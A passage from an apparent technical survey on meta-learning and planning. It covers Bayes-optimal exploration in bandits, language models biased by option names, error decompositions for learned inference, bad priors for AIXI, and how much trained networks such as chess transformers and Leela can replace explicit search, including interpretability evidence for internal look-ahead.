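The planner always chooses B first, then stays with it after a win and switches after a loss. It expects each outcome half the time, so it expects to choose B on the next pull with probability 1/2. Its beliefs satisfy the martingale property, but its actions do not, because it first chooses B partly to learn about it, and that reason disappears on the last pull. The test can therefore count against the claim that DPT is a posterior sampler, but it cannot show that an agent trained on return has failed to become Bayes-optimal.

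### General language models in bandit tasks

A general language model can also play a bandit without special training, by reading the results so far and naming its next choice. Its prior then comes from its training text, which includes associations with the words in the prompt. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) measured how much these words matter.

They used three options that always paid 75, 50 and 25, so a single try of each was enough to find the best. They changed only the names. Some were random strings, while others were ranks such as "Highest" and "Lowest", adjectives such as "Phenomenal" and "Repulsive", or descriptions whose value a model could guess from general knowledge. In the misleading version, the best and worst options swapped names. The figures are for a scenario about recommending clothes. They show regret as a share of the largest possible, so 0 means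 always choosing the best option and 1 always choosing the worst:

| Names | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, helpful | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, misleading | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Adjectives, helpful | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Adjectives, misleading | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| General knowledge, helpful | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
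| General knowledge, misleading | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

UCB1, a standard rule that adds a bonus for rarely tried options and does not use their names, scored 0.15. Qwen and Gemini did about as well when the options were named with random strings. When the names were misleading ranks, OLMo chose the worst option almost every time. Ranks and adjectives had little effect on Gemini's choices, but names that drew on general knowledge did affect them in this scenario.

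Using the names can be rational, since an option called "Highest" often is the highest. A Bayesian agent whose prior reflected this would start there too. But unless it were almost certain that the names were accurate, it would also try the alternatives when enough choices remained to benefit from what it found. OLMo explored little even with random strings, so a misleading prior doesn't fully explain its lack of exploration.

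The sign of the rewards also affected how much the models explored. When Austin and colleagues changed the payments to −25, −50 and −75, which kept the differences between the options the same, the models explored much more. In a separate test that fixed the first reward at values between −2 and 2, Qwen and OLMo were far more likely to switch after a negative reward than after a positive one. Gemini showed this effect only in the clothing scenario with general-knowledge names. One explanation is that the models have learned to expect positive rewards, so they treat any negative number as a bad result.

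The main experiments had only ten runs per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain. A warning in the prompt that names might be misleading usually lowered regret when the names were misleading, and usually raised it when they were helpful. Adding an instruction to explore made the models try more options, but the effect on regret varied widely between models, scenarios and types of name.

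## Errors of the learned approximation

Trained networks come close to the Bayes-optimal policy on small tasks but rarely match it. Measuring the difference, as the tests of posterior sampling did for DPT, does not reveal its cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. The network may be unable to represent the right policy, training may have failed to find it, or the tasks the agent meets may differ from the ones it trained on.

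### Where the loss comes from

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average return of a policy $\pi$ on the tasks that the agent actually meets. Write $\pi_{\text{met}}$ for the Bayes-optimal policy for those tasks and $\pi_{\text{train}}$ for the Bayes-optimal policy for the training tasks. Let $\pi_{\text{net}}$ be the policy that earns most on the training tasks among those the network can represent, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that training produced. The agent's loss is then

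$$J(\pi_{\text{met}}) - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{J(\pi_{\text{met}}) - J(\pi_{\text{train}})}_{\text{mismatch}} + \underbrace{J(\pi_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi_{\text{net}})}_{\text{representation}} + \underbrace{J(\pi_{\text{net}}) - J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{training}}$$

If the agent meets the same distribution of tasks that it trained on, the mismatch is zero and neither of the other terms can be negative. Otherwise the errors can offset each other. Suppose a network trains on two-pull bandits with a uniform prior over arm B's success probability, but in the tasks it later meets, that probability follows a Beta(2,2) distribution. The Bayes-optimal policy for the training tasks earns an expected 1.075 on the new ones, while pulling A twice earns 1.10, so the mismatch lowers expected reward by 0.025. A network without memory can do no better than pull A twice. Compared with the Bayes-optimal policy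 for the training tasks, this earns 0.008 less on those tasks but 0.025 more on the new ones, where it happens to be optimal.

Genewein and colleagues saw something similar with their coins whose bias changes at hidden moments. They trained networks on one pattern of changes and tested them on another, with stretches of random length between changes. On the new pattern, the networks did slightly better than the exact algorithm for the old one, and those that had matched that algorithm most closely seemed to do worst.

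Researchers can test whether an error comes from the limits of what a network can represent or from how it was trained by training the same network in another way. Duan and colleagues did this and found that their network matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate it but fell short when it learned from rewards.

### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap, the loss from sharing one function across all cases, is only part of a network's inference error. Even a separate fit for each case falls short if the form of the answer is too simple. VariBAD, for example, can only output Gaussian beliefs. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the two effects separately. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the evidence lower bound, $q$ for the network's output and $q^*$ for the best distribution of the permitted form for that data point,

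$$\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q] = \underbrace{\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q^*]}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[q]}_{\text{amortisation gap}}$$

In the earlier Gaussian example, a network that can only output distributions with variance 1 has an approximation gap of 0.15 nats, even with the best mean for every $x$. Any amortisation gap adds to this.

To find $q^*$, Cremer and colleagues optimised a separate distribution for each of up to 1,000 training images, starting from the prior. They did this for networks that output Gaussians with independent components and for networks with a more flexible family of distributions. The gaps are in nats per image:

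| Images | Family | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Gaussian | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | Gaussian | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| CIFAR-10, simplified (photographs) | Gaussian | 14.75 | 37.47 |
| | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 |

Sharing one function caused more error than the choice of family on the two harder datasets. With the Gaussian family, a larger encoder reduced the amortisation gap for clothes from 4.22 to 3.09, so limited capacity explains only part of the gap. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) warns that an encoder with too much capacity can overfit the training set and do worse on new data.

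The Gaussian's approximation gap on digits is small partly because the decoder adapted to the kind of posterior its encoder could express. In the model trained with Gaussians, the best Gaussian came within 1.43 nats of the exact answer, but in the model trained with the flexible family it fell 24.6 nats short. VariBAD also trains its encoder and decoder together, so its Gaussian beliefs may limit it less than they seem to.

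These measurements concern images, and nats of inference error do not translate directly into lost reward. After a win on arm B in the two-pull bandit, a network that estimated 0.56 instead of the correct 2/3 would still make the right second pull. Sharing can also reduce reward directly. Suppose arm A's known success probability varies evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 from task to task, so the right first pull changes at 5/9. A network that had to start with the same arm in every task would do best with B, earning 1.083 on average instead of the optimal 1.111.

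### A wrong prior in prediction and in action

More capacity and better training do not help when the training tasks give the network the wrong prior. For a predictor, the damage has a limit. Suppose the training mixture $\xi$ is a weighted sum of several task distributions, and the sequences that the predictor meets come from one of them, $\mu$, which has weight $w$. The other terms of the sum cannot be negative, so every sequence satisfies

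$$\xi(x_{1:n}) \ge w\,\mu(x_{1:n})$$

Taking negative logarithms gives

$$-\ln \xi(x_{1:n}) \le -\ln \mu(x_{1:n}) + \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

The earlier bound for a single source therefore extends to a task distribution, so the total excess log loss is at most $\ln(1/w)$. If the true task distribution made up one per cent of the training mixture, the excess loss would be at most 4.6 nats, or an average of less than 0.005 nats per observation over 1,000 observations.

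The bound requires $w$ to be positive. If a predictor gives positive weight only to coins with a bias of 0.4 or 0.6, it will converge to 0.6 for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and will keep losing 0.23 nats per toss on average. The bound also applies only to the exact mixture, and a trained network adds approximation error. If a task distribution has weight 0.01 in training, an error of one nat on its sequences raises the training loss by only 0.01 nats, so training does little to remove it.

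Acting under a wrong prior has no such limit. Suppose the agent in the two-pull bandit holds a Beta(1,3) prior on arm B, with mean 0.25. Even a win would raise the mean only to 0.4, less than the 0.55 that A pays. The agent expects 0.80 from trying B first and 1.10 from pulling A twice, so it never tries B. If B truly pays 90 per cent of the time, the agent earns 1.10 instead of 1.80. With the uniform prior it would have earned 1.765.

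The agent's predictions nevertheless have zero excess log loss, because it observes only arm A, whose success probability it knows. These observations cannot correct its belief about B. If it watched someone else pull B, three wins in a row would raise its estimate of B's success probability to 0.57, enough to change its choice. If B's true success probability is 0.9, the first three pulls all win 73 per cent of the time.

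More pulls do not necessarily help. Under the Beta(1,3) prior, knowing B's exact success probability would add only about 0.01 per pull to the agent's average reward, while the first pull of B lowers the expected immediate reward by 0.30. An agent with 30 pulls will therefore never try B. It earns 16.5 on average, although pulling B every time would have earned 27.

Posterior sampling would escape this trap, because it pulls B whenever a draw from the prior exceeds 0.55. This happens 9 per cent of the time, so over 30 pulls it would have a 94 per cent chance of trying B at least once. If the prior were right, most of those tries would be wasted.

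### Bad universal priors

AIXI is not safe from this problem, even though its prior gives positive weight to every computable environment. The weights depend on the choice of universal computer, since a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. This choice hardly matters for prediction, because changing the computer changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

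Their main construction is the *dogmatic prior*. Take any computable policy $\pi$ and any universal prior $\xi$. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives zero reward for ever after the first deviation. The new prior is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is about 99 per cent sure that it is in $\nu$. Following $\pi$ never changes this belief, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent deviates, it can earn something only in the remaining one per cent of cases, so deviating is worth less than 0.01 on a scale where the highest possible value is 1. AIXI therefore keeps following $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than that.

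The same mixture would be almost harmless as a predictor. Since $\xi' \ge (\varepsilon/2)\,\xi$, the bound from the previous section implies that its total log loss exceeds that of $\xi$ by at most $\ln 200$, or 5.3 nats.

Leike and Hutter apply the result to a simple guessing task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If $\pi$ gets every third bit right and the rest wrong, AIXI with a dogmatic prior for $\pi$ also scores 1/3, less than the 1/2 it would get by guessing at random. In a bandit, AIXI with such a prior can stay forever on any arm that sometimes gives a reward. It still learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, but generally not the value of policies it never tries. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that stops a computable version of AIXI from taking any action.

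Leike and Hutter regard such priors as unnatural, though they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. An arbitrary reweighting of the prior can trap other Bayesian agents as well as AIXI. The one exception they name is that the Bayes-optimal policy converges to the optimum if the environments are ergodic MDPs, in which no mistake is permanent, and the agent's effective horizon grows without limit.

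Extra exploration can overcome a bad prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as one way to add it. But Leike and Hutter point out that an agent that explores enough to be sure of learning must sometimes take actions it believes are very likely to be disastrous. In some environments that belief will be correct.

### Learning to explore during meta-training

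Even with the right training tasks, an agent may never learn that exploration increases its reward. Gathering information helps only once the agent can use it, and the agent can learn to use it only after gathering it, as in Kuo and colleagues' bandit with an oracle arm. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem and proposes a remedy called DREAM.

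They study agents that get an exploration episode before the episodes that count. In their simplest example, one exploratory action reveals which problem the agent is in, and each problem has a single rewarded action. This information, like the oracle's, is useless to an untrained agent. If the agent picks at random among ten exploratory actions a tenth of the time, it takes the revealing one about once in every 100 trials. Its value estimates improve faster for the uninformative actions because it takes them more often, which makes it even less likely to choose the revealing one.

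DREAM avoids this by giving every training problem an identifying label $\mu$. An encoder turns the label into a code $z$, and one policy learns to solve the problem from $z$ without having to explore. The encoder and this policy together maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(z;\mu)\big] - \lambda\, I(z;\mu)$$

where $V$ is the return and $I$ measures how much information $z$ carries about the problem. The penalty removes details that do not help, such as the colour of a kitchen's walls when the task is to find ingredients. A second policy learns to explore. With $\tau_{:t}$ for its history up to step $t$ and $q$ for a network that predicts $z$ from that history, its reward at each step is

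$$\log \frac{q(z \mid \tau_{:t+1})}{q(z \mid \tau_{:t})} - c$$

This is the information gained about $z$, minus a small penalty $c$ per step. In a new problem without a label, the agent explores first, then uses $q$ to infer $z$ from its history and acts on that $z$.

Liu and colleagues tested DREAM in a grid where coloured buses lead to different places in each problem and a map shows their destinations. DREAM learned to visit the map and then take the correct bus. A variant of RL² never learned to explore and walked to the goal instead. Posterior sampling fails in this task even with exact beliefs and unlimited training, as it did when the agent was penalised for observing its rewards.

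The method needs labelled training problems, and it ignores the reward lost while exploring. It therefore does not target the Bayes-optimal policy for an agent whose rewards count from the first step.

*Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2020) introduced HyperX, which keeps the Bayes-optimal target but adds two bonuses to variBAD's rewards during training. One rewards unfamiliar hyperstates, so returning to a familiar state with a new belief counts as new. The other rewards visits to states where the decoder predicts badly, which gives the belief network the data it needs to improve. Training gradually reduces both bonuses so that the final policy maximises the task's own reward.

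They tested HyperX on a simulated running robot that has to find out whether the task is to run forwards or backwards. It gets informative rewards only when it is more than 5 units from its starting point. The best policy is to run out in one direction and turn round if that was wrong. Because there are only two tasks, the researchers could also give an agent the exact belief:

| Belief | Training bonus | Average return |
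|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | −3.0 |
| Exact | Unfamiliar physical states | 639 |
| Exact | Unfamiliar hyperstates | 824 |
| Learned | None (variBAD) | −1.1 |
| Learned | Prediction errors | −0.7 |
| Learned | Unfamiliar hyperstates | 462 |
| Learned | Both (HyperX) | 820 |

The agent with the exact belief and no bonus failed completely, so inference error did not cause its failure. When the bonus covered only physical states, agents ran in one direction, found it was the wrong one, and returned to the unrewarded middle. They had already visited the far side many times, so it no longer earned them a bonus.

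HyperX's exploration bonuses are not always necessary. VariBAD solved sparse-reward versions of two common benchmarks without them, so the bonuses matter mainly when ordinary random behaviour rarely finds anything informative.

### Memorising the training tasks or generalising

A designer can usually train on only a finite sample of the tasks they care about. The Bayes-optimal predictor for that sample gives no weight to any other task. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana et al., 2025) calls this the *memorising predictor*. The *generalising predictor* instead uses the wider distribution that the training tasks came from.

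Suppose the training set contains only two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.7, drawn from a uniform distribution. Over 100 tosses of the second coin, the memorising predictor loses at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, relative to a predictor that knows the bias, while the generalising predictor loses about 1.7 nats. But if a new coin has a bias of 0.95, the memorising predictor settles on 0.7 and loses about 21 nats, while the generalising predictor loses about 2.4.

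Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of prediction task: draws from urns of coloured balls, linear regression and classification. In each, they varied the number of training tasks and the length of training. The transformers' predictions were close to those of the memorising predictor when there were few training tasks, and close to those of the generalising predictor when there were many. With intermediate numbers of tasks, the transformers first generalised and then began to memorise as training continued.

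Wurgaft and colleagues explain the shift towards memorising as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorising fits the training tasks better, but the network has to store every task. The simpler strategy therefore dominates early in training, and memorising gradually replaces it as the better fit counts for more. Adding tasks makes memorising more complex, which delays the shift, and the delay grows superlinearly with the number of tasks. Their formula for this trade-off treats the network's output as a weighted average of the two strategies' predictions. With three fitted parameters and no access to the network's weights, it predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly.

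Longer training can reduce the training error in the earlier decomposition while increasing the loss on new tasks. A designer who checks only performance on the training tasks would not notice this. Training on more varied tasks helps, but Genewein and colleagues cite work by Kirsch and others, using up to $2^{24}$ tasks, which found that the model must also be large enough.

Wurgaft and colleagues studied only prediction. In that setting, a network that has memorised the wrong tasks still receives evidence against them, but an agent that had memorised the goal locations in its training mazes might search only those places and never find out that the goal could be elsewhere.

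### Ambiguity in recorded data

Meta-learning usually lets the agent act in the training environments. In medicine or robotics this may be too expensive, so a designer may have only records of earlier agents. Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2021), in *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a correct belief can be impossible to learn from such records, however many there are.

Suppose one agent learns to reach a reward on the left in its environment, and another learns to reach a reward on the right in a different one. Their records are equally consistent with two environments that have one reward each and with a single environment that has both. A belief network trained on these records therefore has no basis for inferring from a reward on the left that there is none on the right. Dorfman and colleagues call this *MDP ambiguity*. Formally, the data are ambiguous if a single MDP with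 two different policies could have produced the records from two different training environments.

The ambiguity disappears if, for every pair of training environments, both records include the same state and action at which the two differ. For example, both could include a visit to the left, with a reward in only one of them. Frequent, informative rewards usually ensure this because they differ between environments almost everywhere. Sparse rewards often do not, since a well-trained agent goes straight to the goal in its own environment and never visits the places where other environments have theirs.

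If the environments differ only in their rewards, relabelling the rewards in the existing records resolves the ambiguity. If their transitions differ, the designer has to collect data in which agents visit the same informative places in different environments. With suitable data, an agent can learn to explore in ways that none of the recorded agents did. In one task, the goal could lie anywhere on a semicircle, and in most of the recorded behaviour agents went directly to a goal they already knew. The trained agent searched along the semicircle in its first episode and went straight to the goal in its second.

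## How far training can replace search

If a trained agent still makes mistakes, its designer can train it for longer or let it search before each decision. Both take computation, which raises the question of how much of one can replace a given amount of the other. Board games are convenient for measuring this because matches give a clear score and the same network can play with or without search.

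### The exchange rate in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a rhombic board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones used AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns from games against itself while a tree search improves its moves. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training and rated them by playing them against each other.

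Ratings are on the Elo scale, where an agent rated $d$ points above its opponent has an expected score of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, so a 200-point lead gives an expected score of 76 per cent. With the search fixed at 64 nodes per move, ten times as much training computation raised an agent's rating by about 500 points, until it reached perfect play. An agent with twice its opponent's training computation won about two games in three. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the training computation needed for perfect play by about seven. By that estimate, perfect play on a 9 × 9 board needs over 100,000 times as much training computation as on a 3 × 3 board.

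Jones then varied the search on the 9 × 9 board from 1 to 512 nodes per move, without changing the networks. For a given playing strength, ten times as much training replaced about 15 times as much search, down to a search of a single node. Since $\log_{10} 15 \approx 1.18$, this means that players of equal strength satisfy

$$c_{\text{search}} \propto C_{\text{train}}^{-1.18}$$

where $C_{\text{train}}$ is the computation used in training and $c_{\text{search}}$ the computation used for each move.

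The rate relates proportional changes in training and search, but the absolute amounts of computation are very different. Suppose training has taken $10^{15}$ operations and one evaluation of the network takes 500,000, as it did for a small network that could learn to play perfectly on this board. Ten times as much training would let the agent cut its search from 450 nodes per move to 30, saving 210 million operations per move. The agent would have to play about 43 million moves to save the $9 \times 10^{15}$ operations used in the extra training.

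The same relation shows how to divide a budget. For $N$ moves at a fixed strength, the total $C_{\text{train}} + N c_{\text{search}}$ is smallest when

$$C_{\text{train}} = 1.18\, N c_{\text{search}}$$

Training then takes about 54 per cent of all the computation, whatever $N$ is. If the agent has to make 100 times as many moves, the designer should train it about 8 times as much and let it search about a twelfth as much per move. This holds only where Jones's straight-line relation does, and the search cannot be cut below one node.

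Hex has known rules, and both players see the whole board, so the result applies to planning over beliefs only by analogy. A Bayes-adaptive MDP also has known rules once the belief is part of the state, but its outcomes are random, and search may require slow inference to follow even one branch. Search could therefore need more computation relative to training than it does in Hex. Training could also be harder, because the network has to learn how evidence changes the belief as well as how to plan.

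### One position or the whole distribution

The result surprised Jones, who had expected search at decision time to need much less computation than training. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network across the whole distribution of positions.

AlphaZero agents reach some game positions much more often than others. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted how often agents reached each position in Connect Four and Pentago. The frequency of the $n$th most common position was roughly proportional to $1/n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.8 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$, the thousandth most common position occurs a thousandth as often as the most common one. The pattern arises because the game branches, so every game passes through the opening position but few reach any particular later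 one.

In Connect Four, the networks estimated the values of common positions more accurately than those of rare ones, even though the common positions come early in the game and took an exact solver the longest to solve. Larger networks had smaller errors, but the errors still rose as positions became rarer. Search doesn't have this bias because it runs on whichever position has come up.

Extra capacity can even improve a network's estimates for the wrong positions. In Oware and Checkers, many different games converge on a small set of endings, so some late positions are very common. Beyond a certain size, larger networks played these games worse. They estimated the values of late positions more accurately and those of early positions less accurately, although early positions matter more to the result.

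### Chess without search

Chess has too many positions to store, and its strongest programs have long relied on search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how far a trained network could replace that search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, and the work would have taken one processor 8,864 days.

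They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. The network plays by scoring each legal move and picking the one with the highest score, without examining any replies. Memorisation cannot explain its results, because fewer than 2 per cent of the starting positions in the puzzle test were in the training data.

Ruoss and colleagues compared it in a tournament with Stockfish, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero:

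| Player | Search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | None | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
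| Stockfish, the transformer's teacher | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish | 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100% |

The transformer was rated 412 points below its teacher, giving it an expected score of about 9 per cent against it. Adding 400 simulations to Leela's policy network raised its rating by 566 points. How the search divides its time among moves also matters. Stockfish took about the same time per position in both settings, but played much better when it could concentrate on promising moves.

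Against humans in fast games on Lichess, the transformer reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Against other programs there, it reached only 2299. To explain the gap, they suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, that humans resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for such networks because nobody has tested them in games with long thinking times.

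The transformer also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves all appeared certain to win, it could switch from one winning plan to another between moves and never deliver checkmate. To address this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, so play in these games still involved some search.

Later networks play better with much less computation. The reference point for the ratings below is the 2299 rating of Ruoss and colleagues' transformer. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) and *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) present networks whose attention suits the geometry of the board, where a distant square on a bishop's diagonal can matter more than the square next to the bishop.

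| Network | Parameters | Operations per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues | 270 million | 427 billion | 2299 |
| Monroe and Chalmers, policy | 243 million | 12.8 billion | 2347 |
| Monroe and colleagues, policy | 191 million | 7.6 billion | 2374 |
| Monroe and colleagues, value | 191 million | 152 billion | 2466 |

The policy networks need one evaluation per move, while the value network evaluates the position after every legal move. All of them still depend on search for training. Monroe and colleagues, for example, trained on games in which an earlier Leela network had already searched 600 nodes for each move.

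Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the 191-million-parameter policy network through self-play without search. Their best version gained about 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8, and they warn that picking the best of many versions exaggerates the gain. Training another version only on puzzles raised its puzzle score from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent but lowered its Elo rating in actual play by about 258 points.

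The original network was worse at finding forced checkmates that took more moves. It solved 99.9 per cent of mates in one, 98.8 per cent of mates in two, 92.6 per cent in three, 77.2 per cent in four and 58.0 per cent in five. Only a little of this decline comes from longer solutions having more moves to get wrong. A player who found each move with a probability of 99.4 per cent would match the network on mates in two and solve 97 per cent of mates in five. The individual moves must also be harder for the network to find when the mate is further away.

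Deeper search eventually brings smaller gains. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), one network was rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, on that project's own scale, but the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. Monroe and colleagues added over 100 points to the full Leela engine by replacing an older network with a new one of about the same size. The engines and rating scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that once search is deep, a better network can add about as much strength as a large increase in search.

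### Look-ahead inside a single pass

A network that plays without external search may still look ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for this in one of Leela's policy networks, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network keeps separate internal values for each square of the board, which makes those values easier to interpret.

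They kept about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, choosing those that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because these were more likely to require calculation. Each puzzle has a known best line of three moves, in which the opponent's reply counts as the second and the player's next move as the third.

Their main test is called *activation patching*:

1. Make a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affects the network's choice but barely affects the weaker network's.
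2. Run the network on both positions and record its internal values.
3. Run it on the original position again, but replace the values for one square in one layer with those from the changed position.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the correct move fall.

A large fall in the log odds means the network needed the information at that square. In the tenth layer, replacing the values at the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Excluding that square, the first move's landing square and the changed square, the largest fall in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

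Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting that single connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Using a simple trained map, they could predict the third move from the network's internal values with 92 per cent accuracy.

The patching and attention results are stronger evidence than the trained map because they show that the network uses the information. But they come from puzzles chosen to make look-ahead likely. In 83 per cent of these puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in the chosen puzzles where the reply lands on a different square.

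Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work and found information about positions up to seven moves ahead, as well as signs of several alternative lines. The amount of look-ahead depended strongly on the position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) adds that Leela's internal pathways for different candidate moves run largely in parallel, whereas each simulation in a tree search builds on the earlier ones.

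Designers can also train a network to predict the future explicitly. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) does this with a diffusion model, which generates its output by refining it in stages. Its player was 653 Elo points stronger than a transformer trained to predict only the next move. It was also 542 points stronger than a player that used 100 simulations of tree search, though that player was weak, rated 1186.

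### When the network finds the move but does not play it

A network that looks ahead internally may not use the result in its final output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same Leela network by reading out the move it would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the move read out from an intermediate layer was the winning one, but the final output was a different move. Some of these "forgotten puzzles", as they call them, had an immediate checkmate as the answer.

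The researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 such puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects. But later layers gave increasing weight to safety, favouring moves that protected the player's own king or reduced the opponent's threats, whereas the winning move was often a sacrifice. When the researchers shifted the internal values of a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 more puzzles and fail 129 that it had solved before.

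Leela's policy network learns to predict how often a search visits each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average, so the training objective did not cause the errors. Such positions probably never came up in training, so the network followed a pattern that works well in ordinary games. Jones's explanation would lead us to expect this kind of error, because one set of weights has to serve every position.

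An explicit search can correct the policy's wrong move using the same network. In 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the policy selected. A search compares these values, which the policy output does not do, and with enough search the full engine played the correct move.

### Giving a network extra steps

A recurrent network can run for extra steps before it acts, which a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tests whether this helps in a puzzle where a character pushes boxes onto targets. The character cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

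The researchers let the trained network process its hidden state for several steps before its first move in each level, with its weights fixed and no external search. Six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent. Levels with longer solutions gained the most, and success fell slightly with more than 16 steps. In the levels that the network solved only with extra steps, it tended to push the first box onto a target about four moves too early when it didn't have them.

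The network's later moves could be predicted more accurately from its hidden state over the extra steps, which suggests that it was planning rather than just waiting. Most of this ability appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. The researchers are moderately confident that the extra time lets the network find a less short-sighted solution. But the decline after 16 steps shows that the network isn't running a search that keeps improving with more time.

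Language models that write out their reasoning before answering also use extra computation at decision time. Sandmann and colleagues compare such a model to a policy that guides a search through possible chains of reasoning, while reinforcement learning on checkable answers trains the model on the chains that succeed. This resembles AlphaZero, but Jones's rate of 10 to 15 may not carry over. In Hex, a fixed program generates the legal moves and recognises a win, whereas a language model has to produce and check its own steps. Its training therefore also determines whether longer reasoning helps at all. Measuring the rate for language models would require training models with different amounts of computation and testing each on the same questions under several limits on reasoning.

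Chess is not yet well suited to that comparison. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that language models struggle at chess and that no known model had reached competition level by reasoning in words.

### Direct and amortised optimisation in one network

These results support the critics who doubt that systems divide cleanly into Millidge's direct and amortised optimisers. Leela's policy network is amortised by his definition, but its choice of move can depend on later moves. The Sokoban network is also amortised, but it can do better with more computation at decision time.

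The distinction between learned look-ahead and explicit search still matters when the rules or the goal change. A network learns its look-ahead from its training positions, and neither the chess nor the Sokoban experiments show that it would adapt as an explicit search does. The look-ahead is also limited by the number of layers or steps available, and the forgotten puzzles show that other learned heuristics can outweigh it.

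An agent that plans internally in an unknown environment would have to consider its future beliefs as well as its future positions. Wu and colleagues trained networks to choose tools, and the networks changed their choices when more calls remained. Such planning would produce this change, but so could a stored rule. Activation patching could help distinguish the two. In the two-pull bandit, researchers could test whether a network already represents "stay with B after a win" before its first pull, and whether removing that information makes it pull A instead.

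## Combining search with a learned policy, and deciding how long to search

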